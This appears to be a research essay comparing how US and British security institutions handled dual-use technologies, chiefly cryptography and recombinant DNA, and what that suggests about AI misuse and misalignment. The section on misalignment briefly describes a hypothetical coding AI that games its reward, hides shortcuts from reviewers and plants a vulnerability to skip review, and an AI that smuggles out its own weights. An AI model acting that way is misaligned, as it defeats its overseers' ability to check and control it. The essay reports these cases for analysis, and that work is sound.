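# How quickly security institutions adapted to past dual-use technologies, and what that implies for AI misuse and misalignment

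## The argument about AI, and how to measure an institution's delay

A dual-use technology has civilian uses but can also do serious harm. Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertilizer, for example, and terrorists have used it in truck bombs. Security institutions, the public bodies that protect people from hostile acts, are responsible for keeping such technologies out of the wrong hands. They include intelligence agencies, armed forces, police, and the regulators who work with them. Since the 1970s, these institutions in the United States and Britain have had to respond to civilian cryptography (scrambling messages so that only the intended reader can recover them), recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another), synthetic biology (building genetic material to order), cyber intrusion and cheap drones. Their responses varied widely in speed and aim.

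Artificial intelligence is now a dual-use technology too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, calls many dangerous AI capabilities dual use because they bring benefits as well as harms, and proposes blocking only the harmful uses. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that matches skilled people across most mental work.) But unlike drones and gene splicing, an AI system may itself pursue goals that nobody gave it. That difference lies behind an argument about where people who worry about AI should put their effort. Part of that argument is the historical claim that security institutions adapt to new dangers in time.

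### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means that a person or state deliberately uses a technology to do harm, as when a fraudster gets a chatbot to write a convincing email that appears to come from your bank. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends that neither its developer nor its user intended. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) distinguishes the two by whether the people involved wanted the bad outcome, or the AI wanted it and its makers did not.

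*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts any gap between a model's behaviour and what was intended as misalignment. It gives the example of a model that misses the context and advises you to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic. Google DeepMind's researchers use a narrower definition, which depends on whether the cause of the harm lies inside the system or its training. If a chatbot jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, they call that a mistake rather than misalignment.

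Their example of the serious kind is a system that writes software and whose developers reward it each time its code goes into use. It learns to get code into use, which is not quite the same as learning to write good code, and it takes shortcuts where the human reviewers are unlikely to look. Once the developers trust it and relax their checks, it slips in a vulnerability that lets it release code without review.

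Misuse and misalignment are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that once people misuse AI by telling it to act on its own, a misused system and a misaligned one will look much the same except in how the episode began. Google DeepMind's researchers give a mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This overlap matters for the division of labour that the argument proposes, because a defence such as a bank's fraud check works the same way whether a person or an AI started the transfer.

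### An argument in four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI misuse resembles threats that security institutions already handle.
2. Those institutions will adapt to it in time.
3. Misalignment has no owner.
4. Extra effort should go where there is no owner.

If all four hold, anyone with money or working years to add should put them into misalignment.

This argument is a reconstruction. Parts of it appear throughout the debate, but none of the writers below asserts all four steps, and several would reject at least one. Comparisons of the two risks seem to be scarce. *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a search that found expert forecasts without reasons, some opinions on how hard alignment is, and nothing that compared how tractable the two problems are. One person did the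 search in little time, so it is only weak evidence that no such comparison exists. Some AI safety researchers do argue informally, in online discussions, for putting misalignment first, but mostly for other reasons: that misuse is the smaller danger, or that companies can prevent much of it by monitoring their customers.

The best-known defenders of the view that AI resembles earlier dual-use technologies are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a model can lack the context needed to recognise misuse. An attacker who wants to trick a company's employees scans social media, picks targets, has a model write personal messages and then exploits the compromised accounts. No single task in that chain is malicious, and the request for an email doesn't show whether it comes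 from a marketer or a thief. Refusals built into the model will therefore either block honest users or fail to stop the attacker, so the main defences have to come later, through mail filters, browser warnings, operating-system protections and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that these defences "will often look similar to existing protections".

That claim is about what the defences look like, not who will supply them. Private companies, for instance, run most mail filters. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which excludes much of what armed forces and intelligence agencies do. And they would not accept the conclusion. They hold that the same downstream defences protect against misaligned systems, and they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further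 research could settle it, much as further measurements settled whether the asteroid YR4 would hit the earth.

Google DeepMind's researchers take a view of the state's role that is closer to the argument. They judge that police, armies, intelligence services, law and social norms are together "fairly effective at preventing deliberate, severe harm", partly because police stop some attacks before they happen and partly because the threat of prison deters most people.

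Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, describes a limit to the resemblance. His *Two different meanings of "misuse"* separates weak actors who gain a dangerous ability, such as designing a bioweapon, from powerful actors who use AI to increase their power over everyone else. Police and intelligence agencies have long experience with weak actors. In the other case, the misuser may be a government or the legitimate owner of the system, so the institution that is supposed to respond may be part of the problem.

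Few people are committed to defending the claim that institutions will adapt in time, even though the argument about AI depends heavily on it. Narayanan and Kapoor support it indirectly. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adjust. Factories did not see the full productivity gains from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the slow pace of regulation is already a problem. Their evidence on speed comes from hospitals, factories and car makers, where safety rules and old habits slow adoption. Fraudsters have no safety regulator to satisfy, so it is unclear how far this evidence applies to misuse.

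Others expect institutions to struggle. Google DeepMind's researchers praise existing institutions but list ways AI could disrupt them. It could give many more people access to weapons expertise and a large workforce, help attackers avoid detection (though it may also help detect them), and reduce the number of accomplices a plot requires. They add that defensive institutions typically take time to adjust. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, warns in *Catastrophic AI misuse* that if AI speeds up the invention of new weapons of mass destruction, institutions may not keep up.

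In the step about misalignment, an owner is a body with a mandate, staff, money and legal power to reduce a risk. A water utility owns the problem of a burst main because it has the duty, the crew, the budget and the right to dig up the street. Nobody owns a bad smell that the neighbours, the landlord and the council each attribute to someone else. Ownership was also an open question for misuse as recently as 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al.) asked whether there was any clear chain of responsibility for preventing AI-related security problems, and how well existing institutions would suit the role.

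The writers who come closest to saying that misalignment has no owner are arguing that it is neglected, meaning that it receives little effort relative to its size, so extra effort would achieve more. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (March 2023) compares about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 researchers in machine learning as a whole, and counts about seven people on OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems. These figures count researchers, not institutions responsible for the problem. Aschenbrenner also expected society to recognize the problem late and then react with great force, as America did to Covid within a few weeks of February 2020, which suggests he did not think the problem would stay unowned.

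80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives later figures for the number of people working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It reports about 300 in 2022 and 1,100 in an analysis from 2025. 80,000 Hours guesses that the total is a few thousand, not all of them working on power-seeking systems. It compares this with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity that employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

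These numbers support the claim that the work is neglected, but not that no public body is responsible for it. A city with only two restaurant inspectors has made someone responsible for preventing food poisoning but still neglects the problem. Taken literally, "no owner" is also hard to maintain because the AI Security Institute, a British government body, works on both misuse and loss of control (an AI system escaping its developer's or user's direction).

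Two ideas could support the last step of the argument, from the claim that no institution is responsible for a problem to the claim that it deserves extra effort. One is again neglectedness. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, apply it to governments and foundations. They argue that public money that makes chatbots more helpful may only replace what companies would have spent anyway, so it should go to work that companies have less reason to do. But they want that money to reduce both misuse and accidents, in which an AI system acts as nobody intends, so their reasoning does not rank misalignment first.

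The other idea is comparative advantage, under which a group should take the task it does best relative to others, even if it could do several. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still operate and leave the typing to him. By the same reasoning, machine-learning researchers should study misalignment and leave criminals to the police, even if they would be good at catching criminals. This version of the argument can hold even if some institution turns out to be responsible for misalignment already. But it assumes the police are reasonably competent at dealing with criminals who use AI, so it still depends on whether they adapt in time.

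Both ideas treat misuse and misalignment as separate problems, which they may not be. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that both risks are severe and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, since a system that reliably does what it is told will also obey someone who wants to cause harm. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to refuse harmful requests. A tester of the intermediate version, which OpenAI had no plans to release, reported that it tried to satisfy any request, however heinous, and once suggested, by name, AI leaders to assassinate. If alignment work can give the police more misuse to deal with, how well they cope matters even to people who work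 only on alignment.

### Five dates instead of one lag

Whether institutions adapt in time is partly a historical question, and to answer it one needs a way of measuring delay. The response lag is the time from the public demonstration of a capability to a given stage of the official response. The words "a given stage" matter, because officials respond in several steps that can lie decades apart. Five dates describe each case:

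- the demonstration, when somebody shows in public that the capability works;
- the first official recognition, when a public body acknowledges that people could misuse it;
- the first dedicated rule or body, which may be no more than voluntary guidance or a committee;
- the first enforced binding rule, which has the force of law and which officials actually apply;
- the first serious misuse.

One hypothetical gadget copies a door key from a photograph, and another relays a car key's signal so that the car unlocks. For each gadget, the count of years starts on the day somebody first shows it working.

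| Year of | Key copier | Car unlocker |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0 | 0 |
| First official recognition | 1 | 9 |
| First dedicated rule or body | 6 | 10 |
| First enforced binding rule | 24 | 12 |
| First serious misuse | 11 | 15 |
| Mean of the three official lags | 10.3 | 10.3 |

One could truthfully say that the authorities took one year to react to the key copier, or that they took 24. Averaging the official lags is even more misleading. The three lags add up to 31 years for both gadgets (1 + 6 + 24 for the key copier and 9 + 10 + 12 for the car unlocker), so both have a mean of 10.3 years, though their histories have almost nothing in common. Burglars began using the key copier on a large scale after 11 years, so a reader who saw only the average would think the authorities had acted just in time. In fact the enforced rule came 13 years after the burglaries, while the one for the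 car unlocker came three years before the thefts.

The gaps between the dates are more useful than the totals because they help show what caused the delay. Police noticed the key copier within a year but took another 23 years to begin enforcement, which suggests that a legal power was missing, or perhaps that the industry fought the rule. Nobody in government noticed the car unlocker for nine years, but enforcement began three years after that. Better intelligence would have helped with the car unlocker but done little about the key copier.

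The dates have weaknesses. An intelligence agency may recognise a danger in secret long before anyone acknowledges it publicly, so the public record gives only an upper limit on the delay in recognising it. Deciding which event counts as the demonstration takes judgement, since a laboratory result and a product in the shops can be years apart. If no serious misuse is recorded, the rules may have worked, the technology may have been harder to abuse than people feared, or the victims may not know. The order of events can also hint at causes. When a law soon follows an attack, the attack was probably a focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that moves a neglected problem onto the political agenda.

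Most importantly, the dates show how quickly an institution acted, but not whether it acted against the right danger. That calls for a separate record of each institution's blind spots, meaning the dangers or benefits it did not look for despite available evidence.

### Why these five technologies

Cryptography, recombinant DNA, synthetic biology, cyber intrusion and drones resemble AI in several ways. Each had civilian uses that governments did not want to lose. Private companies or university scientists did much of the work, so the state could not simply confine it to secure sites. Small groups could hope to misuse the result. American and British officials also left enough of a public record to date their decisions. The five cover mathematics and software, living material and physical machines, and this variety helps the comparison. They are not independent cases, since synthetic biology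 grew out of recombinant DNA and officials could borrow from the older response.

The obvious omission from these cases is nuclear and chemical weapons, for which states built dedicated regimes. 80,000 Hours points to the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. These are the best precedents for firm control, so leaving them out probably makes institutions look weaker than they can be when governments are frightened enough. But they are a poor match for most AI misuse. Bomb-grade uranium is scarce and hard to make, so inspectors can track it, and governments were the main builders and users of the weapons. Speed did not guarantee safety with nuclear weapons either, as only twelve years separated their first theory from Hiroshima.

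Narayanan and Kapoor would split the nuclear comparison in two. For accidents with otherwise harmless AI, they think the right analogy is nuclear power, which had no arms race. Its dangers fell on the countries that built the reactors and provoked a backlash there.

Leaving out the weapons treaties biases the list towards cases that went badly. Choosing well-known cases does the same, less obviously, because technologies that institutions handled quietly tend not to become famous. The focus on America and Britain matters too, since a state that can order its companies to stop may well move faster.

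None of the five technologies has goals of its own. The closest examples to a misaligned system are a microbe that escapes from a laboratory and a computer worm that spreads further than its author intended, and both do harm by copying themselves, without any plan. The five cases are therefore direct evidence about how institutions deal with people who misuse a technology, but only weak evidence about who would deal with a system that works against everyone's intentions.

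## Cryptography, 1970 to 2026: a fast reaction aimed at the wrong target

Before the 1970s, few people outside government needed strong codes. In the United States, the work belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. Its British counterpart is Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Both employed first-rate mathematicians, so they were as well placed as any security institution to understand a civilian discovery early. NSA did react early, but for the next two decades it worried mostly about losing its ability to read messages.

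### Two discoveries of the same idea

With an ordinary code, sender and recipient must share a secret key before they can talk, so somebody has to carry it from one to the other. Armies can pay for couriers, but strangers doing business over a computer network can't. Public-key cryptography removes the need for a courier because each person makes a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. It is like leaving open padlocks at the post office, where anyone can snap one shut on a box addressed to you but only you can open it.

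The method depends on arithmetic that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Suppose Alice and Bob agree in public on the numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same and sends 19. Alice then raises 19 to the 6th power, Bob raises 8 to the 15th, and after dividing by 23 both get a remainder of 2, a shared secret that neither of them sent. An eavesdropper who saw 5, 23, 8 and 19 would have to work out which power Alice used. That takes seconds here, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on ordinary computers when the numbers have many hundreds of digits.

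Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published this scheme in 1976. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced another, now called RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and 7,000 readers wrote in to request the technical report.

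None of them knew that GCHQ had made the same discoveries first. James Ellis set out the possibility of public-key encryption in two papers of 1970, one for digital and one for analogue messages, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*. Clifford Cocks then found the method now known as RSA, and Malcolm Williamson described the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's method in a Top Secret paper of 1974. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a short history from NSA's history centre, notes that GCHQ said nothing in public until 1997. Secrecy had kept the general idea from the public for six years, and Williamson's method for two, before outside researchers published their own work.

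The British apparently did not recognize the uses of their discovery. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier argues that people who secure military communications don't run into the problems that are obvious to anyone securing business and personal messages. In his account, GCHQ missed both the use of public keys to replace couriers and the digital signature, which lets a recipient check who sent a message.

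Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, lists the government's reasons for wanting to restrict open papers on cryptography. Foreign governments might learn from them to adopt codes that NSA could not easily break, or notice weaknesses in the codes they already had. The papers might also reveal something that endangered American codes. The long service life of code equipment made this worse. Some machines in use in the early 1980s dated from soon after the Second World War, and NSA was designing others to last until 2030. According to an internal NSA lecture of 1981, the agency prized codebreaking above other ways of getting at an enemy's messages because it needs only the scrambled text, usually carries little risk, and can open everything sent in a code once it succeeds.

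### NSA and the academics, 1976 to 1982

Diffie and Hellman presented only the idea at a conference in June 1976 and had a workable method by August. On 15 October an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, compared their work with the classified British papers in a memorandum and concluded that the idea was no longer secret.

The academics heard nothing of this. Their first warning came in July 1977, when Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's articles and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that publishing on cryptography might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found out that he worked for NSA.

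The evidence from the time points to Meyer alone as the source of the warning, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), treats the warning as NSA's own. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in Stanford's alumni magazine, notes that Meyer wrote on Admiral Bobby Ray Inman's first day as NSA director. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised that Hellman speak in place of his two graduate students. The students stood on the stage while he gave their papers, and nobody was prosecuted.

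The secrecy orders of 1978 were legally binding. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office told him that, under a 1951 law, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The letter gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who wanted to market a cheap voice scrambler received a similar order. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. The 1981 lecturer told his colleagues that officials were quite capable of claiming irreparable harm where little or none existed, and gave "past insistence on patent secrecy for trivial devices" as his example.

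Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that he hadn't understood why young researchers cared so much about encryption, since its only buyers apart from governments had been drug dealers. He went to California and asked the researchers. They told him that businesses were coming to depend on computers that anyone might break into, and that the government was not going to supply the protection they needed.

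An internal panel then gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or try persuasion. He first sought a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear information. It had no chance in Congress, which wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration was no keener, so he turned to persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education, with federal money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary one, in which authors could decline to take part or ignore NSA's objections. Authors would send a manuscript to NSA when they sent it to a journal, NSA would explain any objection as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee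 of five.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought a voluntary system might be the first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and the parties resolved both disputes. This is a good record for a scheme with no power to enforce its objections, and Vermeer credits it to real agreement between the agency and the universities. But the test was also easy. Wallerstein points out that the field then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, while the reviewing agency understood the subject thoroughly. NSA still feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, because authors were sending their work to journals at the same time as to NSA.

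NSA also reviewed cryptography proposals sent to NSF, though NSF kept the right to fund them over NSA's objections. In 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the likely results of proposals by Adleman and Rivest would do serious damage, and suggested that they talk to NSA about support instead. NSF funded both, Adleman on condition that he let officials review sensitive results for up to sixty days before publication. NSA's proposal review had already missed its most important case, RSA. NSA had approved the earlier Rivest proposal that paid for that work because its wording was so general that the reviewers did not spot the threat.

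Standards gave NSA more influence. In January 1977 the National Bureau of Standards published the Data Encryption Standard, a code for unclassified government data that banks and other businesses also adopted. IBM had designed it with a 64-bit key, NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise left 1/256 as many keys as IBM's design and 256 times as many as NSA's preference. In 1979 Inman called the accusation that NSA had tampered with the standard "totally false". Declassified documents show that this was misleading at best. He has since described the aim as a code good enough to protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country determined to break it. So NSA did give some weight to protecting other people's data, as long as it could still hope to break the code itself.

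### Products instead of papers: the 1990s

Inman said the review scheme ran for about ten years and then fell apart because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. By that time the dispute had moved from papers to products. American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Vermeer writes that, in practice, products above a certain strength failed the export review unless they had key escrow, with someone keeping a spare key for the authorities.

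The rule could do little about software. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with public keys, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent about three years considering whether this amounted to exporting arms without a licence, then dropped the case without charging him.

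The Clinton administration responded to such programs with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones designed by NSA. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy split in two halves between two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a court order could use the serial number to obtain the two halves, decrypt the call's key and listen. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check.

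Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the check was too weak. It was only 16 bits long, so one random block in 65,536 would pass, and a computer could try blocks until one did. The other phone would then accept the call and Clipper would encrypt it as usual, but the block would be useless to the police. Few people bought Clipper phones anyway. Foreign customers and criminals both had an obvious reason to avoid a phone to which the American government held the key.

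The policy became harder to defend in 1996, when a committee of scientists, lawyers and former officials published the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. The committee concluded, as Vermeer reports, that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages" and that American policy did not meet society's needs. The policy also lost in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence, and a federal judge and then an appeals panel agreed that the First Amendment covers source code. The administration moved licensing of commercial encryption from the State Department, which handles weapons, to the Commerce Department, which handles civilian goods with military uses. Within a few years of the report, it had dropped most of the restrictions, though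 governments later tried export controls again on intrusion software.

Vermeer's assessment of the controls is mostly negative. They very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users, who probably worried the agencies most, got it anyway. American software firms seem to have lost sales to foreign competitors. The controls also did lasting damage to security. To satisfy the export rules, engineers wrote deliberately weak "export-grade" codes into common standards, where they stayed long after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick some websites and browsers into using them. A related flaw turned up in 2023 in a radio standard that public safety organisations use internationally.

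### Weighing the loss against the protection

NSA made its mistake even though the case for encryption as protection had reached it early. Nobody in the government had the job of acting on that case. In 1977 Hellman wrote to Stanford's lawyer that inadequate commercial cryptography posed "an internal national security threat", and Inman heard much the same from the Californians. Wallerstein's list of official concerns even includes the possibility that foreign agents could cause economic chaos by tampering with data, in which case too much secrecy would itself harm national security.

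That gap goes back at least to a presidential directive of November 1977, which divided the protection of communications between two departments. The Defense Department protected classified information and other national security communications, and the Commerce Department protected the rest, though telephone companies carried both on the same lines. For both departments, the directive defined the threat as foreign adversaries only. In the NSA lectures of 1981, the lecturer remarked that this left nobody in charge of "domestic" threats, such as fraudsters, industrial spies, drug smugglers and terrorists. Commerce had few people who understood cryptography, and it wanted to help American industry sell codes, while NSA wanted to keep them quiet. NSA therefore had the staff, money and skill to intercept foreign messages, but no agency was responsible for protecting an American bank from an American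 thief.

The lecturer was also "not yet prepared" to accept public-key cryptography as a wave of the future. He objected that the keys had to be about 1,000 bits long, that a single transmission error ruined the whole message, and that anyone could write to you under a false name. Some of these objections were fair for the computers of 1981, although Diffie and Hellman had already proposed digital signatures, which largely address the problem of false names. He was right that businesses weren't rushing to buy encryption, but he didn't foresee how much of ordinary life would move onto computer networks, the trend Hellman had been pointing to.

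Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, warned in 1979 that the world's growing knowledge of cryptography would erode the agency's advantage. Inman now says the damage was smaller than he had expected, because hardly anyone outside governments wanted the new codes. Hellman adds that people who do use them often make mistakes that let codebreakers in. Bomgardner agrees that NSA went on doing its job, though an agency's own historian may be less likely than an outsider to report that it had failed. If export controls slowed the spread of strong codes, they may be part of the reason the harm was small, but we cannot know what would have happened without them.

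Inman has nevertheless changed his mind about priorities. Asked whether he would decide the same way again, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could protect companies' information as well as the government's. He cited the theft of F-35 fighter design data as an example of the harm weak security outside government can cause.

The police arguably have a better case than the spies, because their targets are more likely to use whatever is on their phones. They complain that investigations are "going dark" because companies served with a warrant have nothing readable to hand over. Terrorists turned to encryption early. Ramzi Yousef, who planned the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, kept encrypted files about a plot to blow up airliners on a laptop that police seized in Manila. Encryption surely blocks some serious investigations, but there is no trustworthy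 estimate of how many. For a time the FBI publicised a figure of several thousand locked phones that it could not open, then admitted that faulty software had greatly overcounted them.

### Salt Typhoon and the order to Apple

In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state, had broken into several large phone companies. The hackers stole customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that the companies held because of court-ordered surveillance requests. Phone companies can read the ordinary texts they carry, so an intruder in the network can read them too. That December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that advises on computer defence, told people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use only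 end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. So 47 years after Hellman's memo, a security agency was urging officials to use the sort of tool that its predecessors had tried to hold back. The old disagreement continued, however, because the FBI still wanted companies to be able to answer warrants.

Britain was moving the other way. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the government had served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the means to help with authorised surveillance. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that extends end-to-end encryption to iCloud backups, photos and notes, so that Apple can't read them. Apple responded that month by withdrawing the feature from new British users, as IBTimes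 UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* describes. Without the feature, Apple holds the keys and can answer a legal request, but anyone who steals or misuses those keys can also read the data.

The British government says it needs such powers against terrorism and child sexual abuse. It denies wanting blanket access and says that a court must authorise each request to see an individual account, according to Silicon UK's *Court Rejects UK Government Bid For Secrecy On Apple Case*. Apple says that any means of access weakens the product for everyone, however carefully the law limits its use. Both can be right, because a warrant limits what the police can do but doesn't stop a thief from exploiting the same access. There is no public estimate of how many crimes the access would solve or how many thefts the encryption would prevent.

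The first notice reportedly covered users outside Britain too, and the British government withdrew it after objections from the US, which had promoted the Clipper chip thirty years earlier. Britain then issued a second notice for British users only. Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* reports that Apple had challenged that one too by August 2026. Later that year the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that the notice exists (The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* quotes the judgment). The notice still stands, and Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable in Britain. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* says a final hearing is expected in 2027.

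### The five dates

| Stage | Event | Time since demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | June 1976: Diffie and Hellman present the idea | n/a |
| First official recognition | October 1976: NSA's internal memorandum | 4 months |
| First dedicated rule or body | 1980: Public Cryptography Study Group | about 4 years |
| First enforced binding rule | Spring 1978: secrecy order on Davida | just under 2 years |
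| First serious misuse | No agreed date; ransomware in the 2010s is one candidate | more than 30 years |

The recognition date is known only because NSA later released its records. Someone using only public statements would probably choose 1979, when the agency began to argue its case openly, and overstate the delay by more than two years.

The binding rule came before the dedicated body because officials could use two existing laws, the patent secrecy law of 1951 and the arms export law of 1976. This let them act quickly, but it also meant applying rules written for weapons and military inventions to university professors and small businesses, and they had to withdraw the secrecy orders within months. The export rules, which mainly affected companies, lasted about twenty years longer.

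Misuse is the hardest row to fill because drug dealers were buying encryption before Diffie and Hellman published anything, and a criminal who only hides his messages leaves no date in the record. Ransomware is easier to see because the criminals lock a victim's files, usually with the help of a public key, and then sell the victim the private key that opens them. None of the official fears that Wallerstein lists involves using encryption itself as a weapon.

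## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1992: accidents regulated, weapons overlooked

The NSA noticed within months that mathematics done by outsiders could affect its work. No American agency watched academic biology this way, and the army was closing its biological weapons programme just as gene splicing became possible. The biologists who wanted to do the experiments raised the alarm. They worried about accidents, such as a microbe that infected laboratory workers or escaped and spread. Within a few years, they and the agency that funded their research had written rules to prevent them. By then the Soviet government had secretly decided to use the same technique for weapons. Western governments had no inside witness to this decision until 1989.

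### Berg's tumour virus

DNA carries the instructions for building and running a living thing, and a gene is a stretch of DNA that often holds the instructions for one protein. Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining stretches from two sources, usually two species. For example, a bacterium given the human insulin gene can make human insulin, and so can its descendants. Most people with diabetes who inject insulin now get it from engineered microbes.

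The first worry was about an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, who wanted to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 could make hamster cells grow out of control, and some researchers feared that it might cause cancer in people. In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State telephoned Berg to ask why he wanted to do this. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes a tense conversation in which Berg dismissed the objection. Berg then talked it over with friends and colleagues, and dropped the experiment a few months later. He carried on with a related one, and in 1972 his group reported making a molecule that joined the virus's DNA to genes from *E. coli*.

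Berg had also presented his plans that summer to students at a course in Sicily, where about eighty people stayed up until midnight arguing about them. According to a 1978 book that Cobb quotes, the young Europeans remembered Hitler and wanted to discuss the engineering and control of human beings. Berg preferred to discuss health hazards but had little chance to speak. Over the next four years, the official discussion focused on health hazards, as Berg had wanted.

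### From a letter to federal guidelines

By 1973 biologists could copy pieces of DNA from almost any organism inside bacteria, so the safety question was no longer limited to one virus. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that participants in that June's Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting, decided to make their concerns public. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, did so in a letter to the journal *Science*. The National Academy of Sciences then asked Berg to lead a study committee.

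On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a second letter in *Science*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance, for example to an antibiotic, that their species did not already have. The other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, they also urged caution, but not a halt, over a third kind, which joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. They had no power to enforce the request, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that every laboratory observed the pause, which it calls the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

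The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research in the United States, set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with 16 journalists, to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms. They had little evidence. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed the pause and called out that nobody could even measure the risks.

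The few lawyers at the meeting gave the scientists a practical reason to agree. One of them, Alexander Capron, recalled in a Michigan Public report (2025) that they warned the researchers that others who knew and cared less about the field would step in if scientists did not take the lead. In the end, most participants voted to resume the work under strict precautions.

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that precautions should match the estimated risk. Moving genes between two harmless bacteria might need little more than good laboratory practice, while work with genes from a tumour virus would need a sealed room and a strain of bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published the summary that June as *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*. The NIH guidelines of June 1976, issued 23 months after the call for a pause,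 turned the principle into a federal scheme with four levels of physical containment, several grades of weakened bacteria and a short list of temporarily banned experiments.

### Whom the rules bound

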